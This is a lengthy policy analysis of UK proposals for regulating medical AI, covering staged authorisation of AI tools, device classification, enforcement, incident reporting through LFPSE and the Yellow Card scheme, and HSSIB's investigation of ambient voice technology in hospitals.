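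On liability, the charity asked the Department of Health and Social Care and the MHRA to bring the relevant bodies together and produce guidance, noting that there are few legal test cases. It named NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects healthcare providers. It also wanted the work to cover the whole UK. Medical Protection, by contrast, wanted product liability law updated. The Commission's recommendation on redress would also have the department bring organisations together, but a patient can be compensated without anyone deciding whether the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer was at fault.

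### Helen Hughes on hospitals solving the same problems separately

After the government accepted the recommendations, the charity's chief executive, Helen Hughes (not Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair), returned to the subject in *Patient safety is the missing piece in the AI conversation* (2026), which Health Tech World also carried on 10 November. She argued that AI is reaching health and care faster than the guidance and assurance around it. She wrote that almost any NHS organisation would have AI somewhere, perhaps drafting clinical notes, helping to manage demand, or in a pilot that someone is "quietly running on their own initiative".

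Although this is an impression rather than a count, the quiet pilots deserve attention. DCB0160 and the Commission's readiness tools depend on a hospital knowing which products its staff use. If a doctor dictates letters into an app on a personal phone, the hospital has no hazard log for the app and no contract with its supplier. Stricter approval might make this worse if busy staff find the official route too slow. Hospitals need a way for staff to admit to such pilots without fear of punishment, so that a clinical safety officer can look at them.

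Helen Hughes was mainly concerned that organisations too often solve the same problems separately. She also thought much of the work on AI pays too little attention to patient safety or the safety of the wider system. The charity had already published articles and answered consultations, but decided this was not enough, so it set up Patient Safety and AI Networks on the hub for the people in industry who build AI and the people in the NHS who buy it. Members can share knowledge, raise problems, spread good practice and try to influence policy.

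The charity held its first roundtable on AI in London in October 2026, within weeks of the government's response. About 70 people attended the event, which was split into two workshops. Shane Tickell, who chairs the health and social care council of the technology trade body techUK, gave the industry's perspective in the morning. Rob Harrison, policy lead in the Commission's secretariat at the MHRA, set out the recommendations in the afternoon.

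The networks overlap with the Commission's proposed collection of emerging practice, but they already exist, while the government's roadmap is not due until spring 2027. They also offer what Helen Hughes called a "safe space", in which a supplier or a hospital may be more willing to describe a failure. Some of that candour may depend on the discussion staying private, which is in tension with the charity's request in February for transparent feedback. A hospital that hears at a workshop about letters with missing allergies can add the hazard to its own log the next day, but it cannot make the manufacturer warn hospitals that did not attend.

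## Earlier access to AI tools with more evidence gathered in use

A manufacturer that wants to sell medical AI in Great Britain must first show that the product meets the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. According to the MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products*, the manufacturer investigates the product clinically, assesses whether it conforms to the regulations, registers it with the agency and then puts it on the market. Legal duties continue after that, but the main decision comes before the first sale. The Commission wants developers to gather more of the evidence after launch, and staged authorisation would let hospitals start using a tool while its developer is still gathering that evidence.

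### How staged authorisation would work

In its press release, the MHRA compared the proposal to L-plates, the signs UK learner drivers display on their cars. A new model would start with limited permission, and its developer would earn fuller authorisation by showing that the model is safe and works well with real patients. The middle column below combines that press release with HTN's account and pharmaphorum's *UK review recommends 'L plates' for new healthcare AIs* (2026). The right-hand column lists questions left unanswered in all three.

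| Step | What the Commission proposed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The MHRA permits limited use of a new model | How much evidence the developer needs before the first patient |
| First users | Healthcare providers that can demonstrate sufficient AI readiness | Who checks their readiness, and whether patients can decline |
| Supervision | Close supervision, with extra risk controls | Whether someone checks every result or only a sample, and who pays |
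| Full authorisation | The developer shows safety and performance in real use | The number of cases, the acceptable error rate and the time limit |
| Withdrawal | A rapid way to remove a tool that becomes unsafe or less effective | Who decides, how quickly, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive |

"Close supervision" could mean several things. In the most cautious arrangement, the software runs in the background, doctors never see its results, and staff later compare them with what the doctors found. A wrong result can't hurt anyone, but the hospital learns nothing about how doctors behave when they see an all-clear. If doctors see the results, a second clinician could check all of them or only some. A trial might reasonably start in the background and end with sample checks. According to pharmaphorum, the Commission wants healthcare professionals always to make the final clinical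 judgement. That rules out letting the software act alone but allows any of these arrangements.

Starting with well-prepared hospitals protects patients but makes the evidence less representative. A hospital that can show it is ready probably has good IT support and enough staff to check results, and a tool that does well there may do worse in a hospital without them. The MHRA could add some ordinary hospitals to the supervised stage before it grants full authorisation.

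The rule for inconclusive evidence may matter most in practice. If permission lapses at the end of the supervised stage, the developer has a strong reason to finish the study on time. If permission continues until someone proves harm, a developer can delay the study without losing customers, and the MHRA may eventually have to withdraw the tool from hospitals that have reorganised their work around it.

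The comparison with learner drivers also has limits. A driving instructor can see the car drifting towards the kerb and brake, but a clinician supervising software that has missed a faint bleed may see only a scan that looks normal. A learner also drives one car at a time, while a model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

### An example: one serious error in 1,000 uses

Suppose, for illustration, that a tool makes a serious error at random, on average once in every 1,000 uses. A trial of 500 cases would have about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding no serious errors. If it found none, the developer could rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates worse than about 1 in 167, which is six times the real rate. The developer would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

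If hospitals then use the tool 50,000 times under supervision, it should make about 50 serious errors, usually between 36 and 64. If supervisors find them all, that is enough to estimate the error rate and look for patterns, such as a cluster of errors from one type of scanner. But if staff report only 5% of the errors, the MHRA would hear of two or three on average, with about an 8% chance of hearing of none. The agency would then know little more than it did after the 500-case trial, although about 50 patients had been exposed to a serious error.

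Careful checking is more useful here than a large number of uses. If clinicians check every result and recognise every error, 5,000 uses should reveal about five errors, twice as many as the MHRA would hear of from 50,000 uses with 5% reporting, and would expose a tenth as many patients to the tool. At five minutes each, 5,000 checks would take about 417 hours, a considerable but manageable amount of work spread across the participating hospitals. Checking all 50,000 would take more than 4,000 hours.

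A developer could also learn more from a small trial by filling it with difficult cases. For software that looks for bleeding on brain scans, 500 scans with faint bleeds would reveal far more misses than 500 ordinary scans, most of which show no bleed. This works only for errors that someone has thought of in advance, so it would not reveal that the software fails on images from a scanner the developer never tested.

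### The case for earlier access and the main safety worry

The strongest argument for the change is that waiting can also harm patients. If doctors working without the tool in the example make the same kind of serious error twice in 1,000 cases, they would make 100 such errors in every 50,000 cases, instead of the 50 expected with the tool. Patients would continue to suffer from these errors while the regulator waited for more certainty, though it would avoid blame for any mistakes by the software.

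A longer trial before launch would not remove all the uncertainty either. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology working group, argued in the MHRA's press release that generative AI can behave differently depending on the circumstances and can evolve once hospitals are using it. Clare Fripp of Philips, which makes medical equipment and software, said evidence from real use can help detect risks and improve products. Her company would benefit from earlier sales, but the example supports her point in the case of rare errors, provided someone looks for them.

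The MHRA's press release also promoted the staged route as a way to give UK patients "world-first access" to promising models. A drawback of being first is that no other country will have had time to find the models' faults.

The strongest safety worry is that patients will be exposed to an unproven tool while little of the supervision meant to protect them takes place. A hospital short of radiologists has the most to gain from software that reads scans, but it also has the fewest people to check the results. If staff stop checking, patients take the early risk and the regulator doesn't get the evidence that was supposed to justify it. According to the minutes of the National AI Commission's third meeting, commissioners discussed whether healthcare providers can monitor products after launch, and raised providers' digital infrastructure and leadership. They also considered using test beds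 to develop new approaches to monitoring.

The Commission's safeguards address much of this. Only providers that can demonstrate readiness would take part, they would use extra risk controls, and the MHRA could quickly withdraw the tool. In their foreword to the MHRA-published report, Denniston and Henrietta Hughes wrote that the system should keep out technologies that are "unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready". Staged authorisation fits that aim if a tool must be ready for supervised use before the first stage begins.

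The safeguards would be more convincing if a hospital's continued access depended on its clinicians checking the results. Each hospital could report monthly how many results its clinicians had checked, and temporarily lose access if the number fell too low. The accounts by the MHRA, HTN and pharmaphorum mention no such condition.

### Software that manufacturers place in the lowest risk class

Without staged authorisation, some products would still launch without a rigorous assessment. UK law sorts most medical devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. An organisation designated by the MHRA, called an approved body, assesses whether higher-risk devices meet the rules. Manufacturers of most Class I devices declare this themselves and register the product with the MHRA. The classes come from European rules of the 1990s, which depend heavily on how a device acts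 on the body. Software that only displays information hardly acts on the body, so it can fall into Class I even when a doctor relies on it for an important decision.

According to HTN, the Commission found that self-declaration leaves a limited understanding of these products' risks and benefits. It wants a classification system that accounts for clinical risk and the device's whole life, with a proportionate approach to products whose risk really is low. Under stricter classification, a small company may delay or abandon a harmless product because outside assessment takes time and money.

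The classes also determine whether staged authorisation would tighten or loosen the rules. A tool that now needs an approved body's assessment might reach patients sooner, with less evidence. A tool that its manufacturer can now place in Class I would face more supervision, but the manufacturer would have little reason to apply when it can register the product and sell it without staged authorisation. Unless the MHRA changes the classes first, the staged route may attract mainly products that already get outside scrutiny.

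One product can also do several things with different risks. Robinson reported that the Commission recommended that the MHRA consider a function-based approach. Under this approach, ambient voice software that transcribes a consultation and also suggests a diagnosis might face light rules for the transcript and stricter ones for the diagnosis. A change in how people use a function would be harder to deal with. For example, doctors might start using a summary written as a memory aid to decide which patients to see first. A symptom missing from the summary could then delay urgent care, even though the software had not changed. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop where participants examined how functions, integration with other systems and real-world use can change a product's scope and class.

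### Enforcement and fines

ABHI, the manufacturers' trade association, wants better enforcement. It told the MHRA that enforcement has been "especially low-visibility" where manufacturers declare their own products to be Class I, and that regulation "loses its levelling function" unless enforcement is credible and proportionate to risk. Without such enforcement, a company that pays for thorough testing can lose sales to a competitor that declares a similar product low-risk and avoids the expense.

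The Commission recommended stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including fines. HTN reported that these would apply to manufacturers that fail to comply with legal requirements. A manufacturer could therefore be fined for breaking a monitoring rule even if no patient was harmed, but not for a harmful error if it had followed every rule. pharmaphorum reported more broadly that liability law needs updating so that developers face penalties if their AI causes problems. HTN's narrower version fits better with Medical Protection's complaint that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law.

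Fines deter only if the regulator is likely to discover the breach. To use invented figures again, if a manufacturer would save £1 million by concealing a fault and the MHRA uncovers one such case in ten, any fine below £10 million would leave the manufacturer better off on average. If the MHRA uncovered one in five, a £5 million fine would be enough to cancel the gain. Neither HTN nor the MHRA's press release gives a figure for the fines, but better monitoring would make fines of any size more effective.

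Badly designed fines could also discourage monitoring. The Commission wants manufacturers to report declining performance, but a manufacturer that expects a fine for the decline itself has a reason not to measure it. The heaviest penalties should therefore be for concealing a problem or failing to look for one, with leniency for prompt reports.

The Commission's proposal to let the public search adverse incidents by device creates a similar problem. With the figures in the earlier example, a tool under full supervision would have 50 serious errors on its public record, and an identical tool with 5% reporting would have two or three. A hospital comparing the two records would probably buy the tool that staff had watched less carefully. The MHRA could reduce this risk by publishing the number of uses and the amount of checking alongside the incidents.

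### What AI Airlock found about monitoring

AI Airlock, the sandbox for AI devices, began in 2024. The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) announced the results of the sandbox's second phase in June 2026.

That phase included a workshop on 11 February 2026 about post-market surveillance and planned changes to AI devices. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* describes it as a simulation, run as an interactive roundtable for people with a broad range of expertise. In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer states in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must achieve. If the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking fresh approval each time.

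NHS England tried a similar idea on an actual product. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes applying new regulatory ideas to a tool based on a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text, to explore how future regulation could allow faster and more frequent updates. Templeman-Coleman works for NHS England and wrote as a participant, not as an outside evaluator.

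The Phase 2 findings on the limits of controlled testing support gathering evidence in hospitals, as staged authorisation would. But the findings also cast doubt on treating human oversight as a fixed control, and oversight is one of the staged route's main safeguards. The amount and quality of checking would therefore need monitoring throughout the supervised stage.

A simulation can show that a monitoring plan makes no one responsible for acting on a bad result, but it can't measure how many errors staff in a busy hospital would miss or fail to report. Developers also apply to join AI Airlock, so participants may be more willing than most to have their products scrutinised. The programme therefore provides better evidence about what a monitoring plan should contain than about whether ordinary hospitals could carry it out.

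Frequent updates make the evidence harder to gather. If the developer in the earlier example released five versions over the 50,000 uses, each version would have about 10,000 uses and ten expected errors. Supervisors who found every error would probably notice if one version made 20. If 5% of errors were reported, the faulty version would produce an average of one report instead of 0.5, and nobody could distinguish that difference from chance. The developer would also need to know which version produced each error. The staged route therefore needs the version control and traceability that the Commission recommended, and the MHRA would have to decide how much evidence about an old version should count towards authorising a new one.

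### Where HSSIB and Flashman stand

Neither Benneyworth's statement for HSSIB nor Flashman's summary includes a position on earlier access. Benneyworth supports lifecycle regulation, which is compatible with collecting more evidence in use, but someone can want closer monitoring after launch without accepting less evidence before it. She called transparency, learning and continuous improvement essential as AI becomes more embedded in care. She also wrote that HSSIB would carefully consider the Commission's recommendations as its investigation of ambient voice technology progresses, so HSSIB may say more about them later.

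Flashman neutrally describes the shift as "a rebalancing of evidence towards the post-market phase". In February, his charity asked for test sites and continuous monitoring, which would help a staged route work, but this does not show what he thinks of the route.

### What the government promised

Patient Safety Learning and Robinson both report that the government promised only to explore new pathways for staged authorisation. Neither names a first product or hospital for the route, or gives a date by which it would open.

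Work is further ahead on two things the route needs, classification and the monitoring of devices in use. A consultation on classification, which Healthcare Today identified as the Commission's first recommendation, is planned for 2027. The third phase of AI Airlock covers monitoring, and the MHRA says its results will directly inform future guidance and policy. If participants count the errors that hospital staff miss as well as those they report, the agency will have a much better idea of how many supervised uses to require before full authorisation.

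## Reporting and learning from incidents that involve AI

When staff or patients notice an error, other hospitals can benefit only if the information reaches someone able to act on it. LFPSE collects records of what went wrong in patients' care, and the Yellow Card scheme collects reports about particular products. In its statement, HSSIB says it should be easier to raise a concern. The charity Patient Safety Learning says in its February submission that organisations should share what they learn.

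### How a report travels today

Suppose a rheumatologist tells a patient to take methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week. Taking it daily by mistake can be fatal. Ambient voice software drafts the letter to the GP but writes "once a day". The rheumatologist signs the letter, and the GP practice issues a matching prescription. Ten days later the patient arrives at a different hospital with a dangerously low blood count.

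Doctors at the second hospital will probably identify the overdose quickly, but are much less likely to identify the software's part in it. They see a GP's prescription that matches a consultant's signed letter, which may not be marked as drafted by software. The clinic or its supplier may still have the draft and the recording, but might never hear what happened to the patient. If the supplier has deleted the recording, it may be impossible to tell whether the rheumatologist misspoke or the software transcribed the words wrongly.

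Staff at the second hospital would normally record the overdose in their own incident system, which sends the record on to LFPSE. They can mention AI in the written description, but finding that information in LFPSE later is harder. A search for "AI" would miss a record in which staff gave only the product's brand name or blamed a typing error in a clinic letter. A dedicated field for AI can help only when the person completing the form knows that software was involved.

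Yellow Card reports need to identify the product involved. The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service, which advises organisations that adopt AI tools, encourages anyone with concerns or direct evidence of failures to report them through the scheme. According to the GP magazine Pulse, the MHRA wants reports of suspected inaccuracies as well as adverse incidents, so a doctor who spots a wrong dose before signing has a reason to report it too.

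The methotrexate letter exposes a gap in reporting, however. The Yellow Card scheme covers medicines and devices, but under the MHRA's guidance, software that only drafts letters for a clinician to review is not a medical device. The MHRA told Pulse that health professionals should use only tools registered as devices, which would avoid the problem. Its guidance on ambient voice technology is less strict and, HTN reported, asks users of unregulated products to consider carefully what information and practices they need to deploy them safely.

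The MHRA's *AI Airlock PMS Simulation Report* (2025) explains that if the software is a medical device, its manufacturer has a legal duty to monitor it for safety concerns and keep an up-to-date assessment of its benefits and risks. Manufacturers report incidents to the agency through its Manufacturer's Online Reporting Environment (MORE) website. Under rules in force in Great Britain since June 2025, a manufacturer generally has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died or unexpectedly become seriously ill, and two if there is a serious threat to public health. It must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, which could be a sign that a model is slowly getting worse.

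These deadlines run from the day the manufacturer learns of the incident. If neither hospital contacts the supplier, the clock never starts.

| Where the information should go | What it is for | How the AI's role can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| LFPSE | Learning from problems in patients' care | The person recording the incident does not know that software was involved |
| Yellow Card scheme | Finding unsafe medicines and devices | Staff do not know that the scheme covers AI, or the product is not a device |
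| Manufacturer's report through MORE | Alerting the MHRA to serious incidents with a device | Nobody tells the manufacturer |

### How much goes unreported

Healthcare professionals who answered the call for evidence were concerned that staff under-report safety incidents in general, and they named workload as a significant cause. Healthcare providers described the practical difficulty of running incident reporting consistently across different settings. The MHRA's summary of these concerns is evidence that people who work in the health service see a problem, but it gives no estimate of how many incidents go unreported and can't show whether AI makes the problem worse.

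There is reason to expect AI to make it worse. Correcting a draft is a normal part of using ambient voice software, so a doctor who changes "once a day" to "once a week" may not think of it as an incident. Patient safety specialists would call it a near miss, an error caught before it did harm. Near misses are valuable because they show what the software gets wrong before a patient is harmed. One public body told the Commission that monitoring should include root-cause analysis of near misses as well as errors and false negatives.

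Asking staff to report every inaccuracy would not work. The deal with the supplier Heidi covers more than 70,000 clinicians in hospital and community trusts. If each of them reported one inaccuracy a week for 44 working weeks, they would send more than three million reports a year. Some respondents asked for guidance on what to report, which they probably need given this potential volume. A sensible rule might be to report any error that reached a patient, and any near miss that could have caused serious harm or keeps happening.

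Software could count most of the other near misses. A hospital could compare each draft with the version the doctor signed, and count changes to drug names, doses and allergies separately from changes of style. This would take no extra time from the doctor. It would not find errors the doctor overlooked, because they would be the same in the draft and the signed letter.

To find errors that staff haven't reported, someone has to check a sample of signed letters against the recordings. Suppose a hospital checks 2,000 letters and finds 20 serious errors, of which staff had reported one. Its best estimate is that staff report 5% of such errors, but with a sample of only 20 errors, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 25%. Several hospitals would need to pool their samples to get a useful estimate. They would also have to keep recordings long enough to check them,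 which some patients may not want.

### What the Commission recommended

#### Incident data and LFPSE

Two of the Commission's recommendations on incident data are for more regular performance reports and a process for manufacturers to report declining performance. Both would produce information even when nobody on a ward reports an incident. An industry respondent to the call for evidence similarly wanted monitoring to move away from "reactive incident reporting".

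HTN's account of the other recommendations on reporting mentions the Yellow Card scheme but not LFPSE. One of them, on "developing reporting and information sharing", could easily include LFPSE, so the Commission may still have given the service a task. There is a good case for doing so, because staff who see harm without suspecting a product will generally record it in LFPSE, if they record it anywhere. Even with a better Yellow Card form, the doctors treating the methotrexate overdose would not report it there if they blamed the GP.

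One advantage of the MHRA's scheme is that it covers the whole UK, while LFPSE covers only England. A fault that appears once each in Leeds, Cardiff and Glasgow would be easier to recognise if all three reports went to the same place.

#### Feedback to people who report

At their third meeting, in December 2025, the commissioners considered how to improve "feedback loops" with healthcare professionals and providers on the incidents they report, according to the National AI Commission minutes. They also chose access to patient and safety data as one of the meeting's four main subjects. The chair said the discussion would inform the final report.

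The MHRA already has some of the tools for this. It wrote in a consultation summary that its reporting system, SafetyConnect, allows better interaction with people who submit Yellow Card reports. This is the agency's assessment of its own system, and "interaction" could mean only asking reporters for missing details. A doctor who reported the methotrexate letter would want to know whether other clinics had seen the same error, whether the supplier had fixed it, and whether the software was safe to use in the meantime.

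After the government's response, the MHRA said the recommendations could make it easier for healthcare professionals to give feedback on AI tools and report problems. Easier reporting would not by itself bring better replies, which take more staff because somebody at the MHRA has to read each report, investigate and write back.

#### A public database

The MHRA said in its press release that the proposed public search for safety information about AI devices would build on tools such as the agency's Interactive Drug Analysis Profiles. Those profiles show the suspected side effects that people have reported for each medicine, but not how often the side effects occur or whether the medicine caused them.

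A database of AI devices would have the same limits. Each entry would need to give the software version as well as the number of uses and the amount of checking. A medicine may keep the same formula for decades, but a manufacturer might correct a fault in AI software within a month. Without version numbers, a patient could read about a fault that no longer exists, or trust a good record that belongs to an older model.

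The press release describes the search as covering medical devices. A patient who looked up letter-drafting software that isn't a medical device might find no entry and mistake that for a clean record. A short notice explaining which products the database leaves out would reduce that risk.

#### Telling patients when AI is used

The Commission's proposal to tell patients about AI could also improve incident reports. A clinic letter might include the line "drafted with ambient voice software and checked by Dr Shah", with the product's name and version. If the patient, the GP, the pharmacist or a doctor at another hospital then found an error in the letter, they would know that the software might have caused it. Healthcare professionals who answered the call for evidence wanted a proportionate approach to explaining AI, and one line in a letter seems proportionate.

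Some invented figures illustrate how much this could help. Suppose faulty drafts harm 100 patients, and someone traces the harm to the letter in 60 cases. In 30 of those, the person also discovers that software wrote the letter, and a third of these discoveries lead to a report, so the MHRA hears of 10 cases. If a line on the letter helped people discover the software's role in 54 of the 60 cases, the MHRA would hear of 18. Without that line, but with reporting easy enough for two thirds of people to do it, the MHRA would hear of 20. With both changes, it would hear of 36.

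Hospitals in England already have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients about incidents that cause significant harm, explain what they know and apologise. An honest explanation would include the software's role, but the hospital must first find out what that role was. Patients and members of the public asked the Commission for clearer communication when things go wrong and more openness about where AI is used in their care. Recording the software's role at the time of the consultation would help hospitals with both.

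#### Raising concerns

Patients can already use the Yellow Card scheme, complain to the hospital or speak to its patient advice service. But the right route may depend on whether the MHRA classes the software as a medical device, which few patients know. It would help if hospitals accepted patients' concerns in any form and forwarded them to the right scheme.

Some AI harm happens outside hospitals. The commissioners' December meeting also covered AI systems that companies sell or offer directly to consumers, such as an app that assesses whether a mole looks dangerous. LFPSE depends mainly on staff to record what went wrong, but no staff are present to notice if the app wrongly reassures its user. The user may not connect a late cancer diagnosis with the app's answer a year earlier.

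### HSSIB's and Patient Safety Learning's positions

In her statement for HSSIB, Rosie Benneyworth wanted easy routes for raising concerns but did not describe them. She also wanted patients and staff to be able to "share their experiences", which covers more than formal incident reports. For example, a patient may feel uneasy because the doctor kept correcting what was on the screen during a consultation, even though nothing went wrong. If twenty patients tell a hospital this, it has learned something about the software.

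Patient Safety Learning's request for information sharing covers what happens after someone raises a concern. In the methotrexate case, an easy reporting route might get the overdose recorded in one hospital's system. Sharing that report would inform the clinic that sent the letter, the supplier, and other hospitals whose doctors prescribe drugs with weekly doses.

The two positions are compatible, and each needs the other. Without a way to share reports, easy reporting routes could leave thousands of concerns in separate hospitals, and a good sharing system would have little to share if nobody reported anything. Patient Safety Learning also wanted patients' experiences to inform monitoring, which overlaps with HSSIB's position. Flashman tagged his article "LFPSE", but the opening summary contains no opinion of the service.

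Sharing can expose confidential patient data, a risk that the charity's published summary does not discuss. Some respondents to the call for evidence worried that monitoring would give manufacturers inappropriate access to this data. A supplier investigating the methotrexate letter would reasonably ask for the recording, which may include the patient's family history or an account of a relationship. The hospital could listen to the recording itself and send the supplier only the sentence about the drug, the software version and the faulty draft. That would be enough for most faults, but a developer investigating why the model makes a particular kind of mistake may need many full examples.

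### A national AI incident system or better existing schemes

Several respondents to the call for evidence proposed a national reporting system for AI incidents. They argued that one central system would make it easier to spot patterns across hospitals and detect problems early. One healthcare professional wanted the system to mirror the Yellow Card scheme and accept reports of errors, hallucinations (plausible statements the software has made up), misdiagnoses and incorrect treatment recommendations.

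Some of that demand may come from people who do not know that the Yellow Card scheme already covers AI-enabled devices. Publicising the scheme to them would cost much less than building a new system. The strongest argument for a new system is that publicity would not help with software that falls outside the definition of a device.

A separate system would also need a definition of AI, which staff would have to apply at the end of a shift. Many of them could not tell whether a warning on their screen came from a machine learning model or a simple rule. They would have a third form to consider, when workload already discourages them from completing the first two. The doctors treating the methotrexate overdose would have no reason to open an AI form, because they would think they were dealing with a prescribing error.

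Improving the existing schemes is therefore the better first step, provided this includes connecting them. Staff could fill in one form in the hospital's incident system, which would send the relevant parts to LFPSE and the MHRA. If someone later discovered that software had drafted the letter, they could add this to the same record. Analysts could then search both schemes for incidents involving AI, which would provide most of the expected benefits of a national system. The MHRA and the NHS would need to agree who handles reports about AI that is not a medical device, but a small central team could handle them without a new form.

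Industry also supports this approach, at least in outline. ABHI told the MHRA that existing frameworks for reporting adverse events should support effective reporting for AI. Other industry respondents asked for clearer guidance on how incident reports fit into the monitoring that manufacturers must do. Connecting many hospitals' incident systems to another national body, and paying for that technical work, is likely to be harder.

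Whichever system collects the reports needs to separate faults in the product from problems in how people used it. Caroline Corby, chair of the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health professionals, said in the MHRA's press release that professionals need clarity about what is expected of them. A report labelled only "AI error" would not provide that clarity. In the methotrexate case, the software may have wrongly transcribed a clear instruction, or the hospital may have installed it with a template that fills in "daily" by default. The rheumatologist may also have signed forty letters in ten minutes. The supplier, the hospital and the rheumatologist would each need to change something different.

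The person who first reports the incident will rarely know which explanation is right, so requiring one on the form will produce guesses. It would be better for the form to ask what the software produced and what people did with it, and to leave the cause to whoever reviews the case. More than one explanation may be true. Problems with how people use the software should also reach the manufacturer, because if doctors at thirty hospitals overlook the same line in a draft, the manufacturer can probably prevent the error by moving the line.

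The government's roadmap, which Patient Safety Learning reported is due by spring 2027, should make clear whether LFPSE has a role in this.

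## What safety investigation can add

An incident report may show that a letter was wrong, but it seldom explains why nobody noticed or whether other hospitals would have. HSSIB investigates these questions. Its predecessor, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, started in 2017 and was modelled on accident investigators in other industries. HSSIB replaced it in October 2023, with legal powers under the Health and Care Act 2022.

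### How HSSIB investigates

Patients, families and staff can all suggest subjects for HSSIB to investigate. HSSIB's *Investigator training and statutory powers* lists the criteria for choosing among them: the potential harm to patients and staff, the scale of the problem, health inequalities, and the chance that an investigation will lead to improvement. HSSIB can also investigate private healthcare if the lessons might improve NHS services. The health secretary can direct HSSIB to investigate a subject, but this has been unusual. Rosie Benneyworth told MPs on 16 June 2026 that a previous health secretary had directed one set of investigations, into mental health inpatient care (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*, 2026).

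HSSIB's investigators have strong powers to obtain evidence. HSSIB says they can enter any premises in England without notice, except private homes, inspect equipment and copy documents. They can also take items away unless this would put a patient at risk. They can copy any document that can be viewed using equipment on the premises, which should include a draft letter stored on a supplier's server if the hospital can open it on its own screens. The law firm Bevan Brittan adds, in *Health and Care Act 2022 regulatory changes*, that HSSIB can issue a notice requiring any person to provide information. Anyone who ignores the notice without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly gives false information, commits an offence.

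Witnesses receive strong protection in return, known as protected disclosure or "safe space". According to HSSIB's *How we investigate*, certain evidence from an investigation must stay confidential, and knowingly or recklessly disclosing it is an offence. HSSIB doesn't name individuals or organisations in its reports, which courts can't usually admit as evidence. A doctor who signs forty drafted letters in ten minutes might deny it to an employer, but could admit it to an investigator and explain that the clinic leaves no other time for it.

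The protection has exceptions. Benneyworth told the MPs that HSSIB has procedures for passing on evidence of crime or significant regulatory concerns. HSSIB's *Sharing information* explains that other organisations can still interview the same people and use their own powers to obtain the same patient notes and administrative records. A patient who sues over a faulty letter can therefore still rely on the letter, though not normally on what the doctor told HSSIB about it.

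HSSIB sends its recommendations to national bodies, never to individual hospitals, and those bodies have to respond. The health minister Karin Smyth told MPs in July 2026 that this requirement is one of the system's mechanisms for accountability (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 59*, 2026). But a body can meet the requirement by explaining why it will do nothing, and HSSIB can't order it to act. HSSIB knows that safety recommendations in general have this weakness, and Benneyworth mentioned an earlier HSSIB report called "Recommendations but no action".

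### How HSSIB differs from the MHRA and the courts

The MHRA assesses whether a product is acceptably safe and complies with the rules, and it can act against a product that fails either test. A court hearing a claim decides whether someone is legally responsible for a particular patient's injury and, if so, how much they must pay. HSSIB can neither take a product off the market nor award compensation. By law, the purpose of its investigations does not include assessing blame or liability, or whether a professional regulator should act against an individual.

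One of Benneyworth's examples shows what an investigator can find by leaving those questions aside. Under national guidance, mental health staff should not use risk assessment tools to predict self-harm, yet HSSIB found staff using them throughout the inpatient settings it looked at. Staff used the tools because they could not move past the first screen of the IT systems until they had ticked a risk assessment box, and because they feared that a coroner would ask them about the tools after a death. HSSIB took action on both problems.

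A product test might have missed this because the software worked as its designers intended, and a disciplinary hearing might have concluded only that a nurse had ignored the guidance. AI tools can become entrenched in the same way. If a hospital's system requires doctors to accept or edit a drafted note before closing a consultation, some doctors will accept notes they haven't read, and more training will do little to prevent this.

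### HSSIB's investigation of ambient voice technology

HSSIB announced the investigation on 6 August 2026, five weeks before the Commission reported. It chose the subject from its own intelligence work and from discussions in which stakeholders, including representatives of national bodies, described potential safety problems. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives three reasons for concern. Hospitals are adopting the technology quickly, before its safety implications are fully understood. National literature and work on adoption have focused more on efficiency than risk. And there are signs that systems for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents are too immature to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks.

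The investigation concentrates on acute hospital care for adults, and has three questions:

- How has ambient voice technology contributed to patient harm, or how might it?
- What are the patient safety risks?
- How do people understand accountability for its safety, both locally and nationally?

HSSIB will apply an analysis framework designed for AI systems in general. It has invited patients, families, carers and staff to describe their experiences. It has not yet published any findings and expects to publish its report in summer 2027. The three concerns are its reasons for starting the investigation, so they are weaker evidence than conclusions it might reach after visiting hospitals.

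The third concern also makes the first question harder to answer, because incident records will not include any harm that staff did not connect with the software. Interviews and observation are better ways to find it. An investigator sitting in a clinic can see a doctor correct the same drug name three times in a morning without reporting it.

The question about accountability may be the most useful for the Commission's model of shared responsibility. HSSIB could interview a supplier, a hospital's clinical safety officer and the doctors in one clinic about who is supposed to catch an omission. If each names someone else, the contract's division of responsibility does not protect patients, even if its wording is clear.

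Suppliers also face light scrutiny before hospitals buy their products. NHS England keeps a registry of ambient voice suppliers, but the companies certify themselves. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) names 19 suppliers on the registry and gives a later total of 23.

#### What earlier investigations suggest

In May 2026, HSSIB reported on its investigation of another kind of hospital software, electronic prescribing and medicines administration (ePMA), which staff use to order drugs and record giving them. *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026), by Bird & Bird, a law firm that advises suppliers, says HSSIB found inadequate national oversight of whether organisations comply with digital clinical safety standards. Those standards include DCB0129 and DCB0160, so the finding suggests that self-approved safety cases are a problem in practice as well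 as in theory.

The investigation also found that hospitals were left to manage most of the risk. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* reported that many trusts lacked the resources, skills or support to assess and manage that risk robustly. Lessons often spread through informal networks, so some hospitals could miss them. HSSIB made recommendations to the MHRA on whether ePMA software counts as a medical device, to NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care on minimum safety standards and checks during purchasing, and to the Care Quality Commission (CQC) on oversight of those standards.

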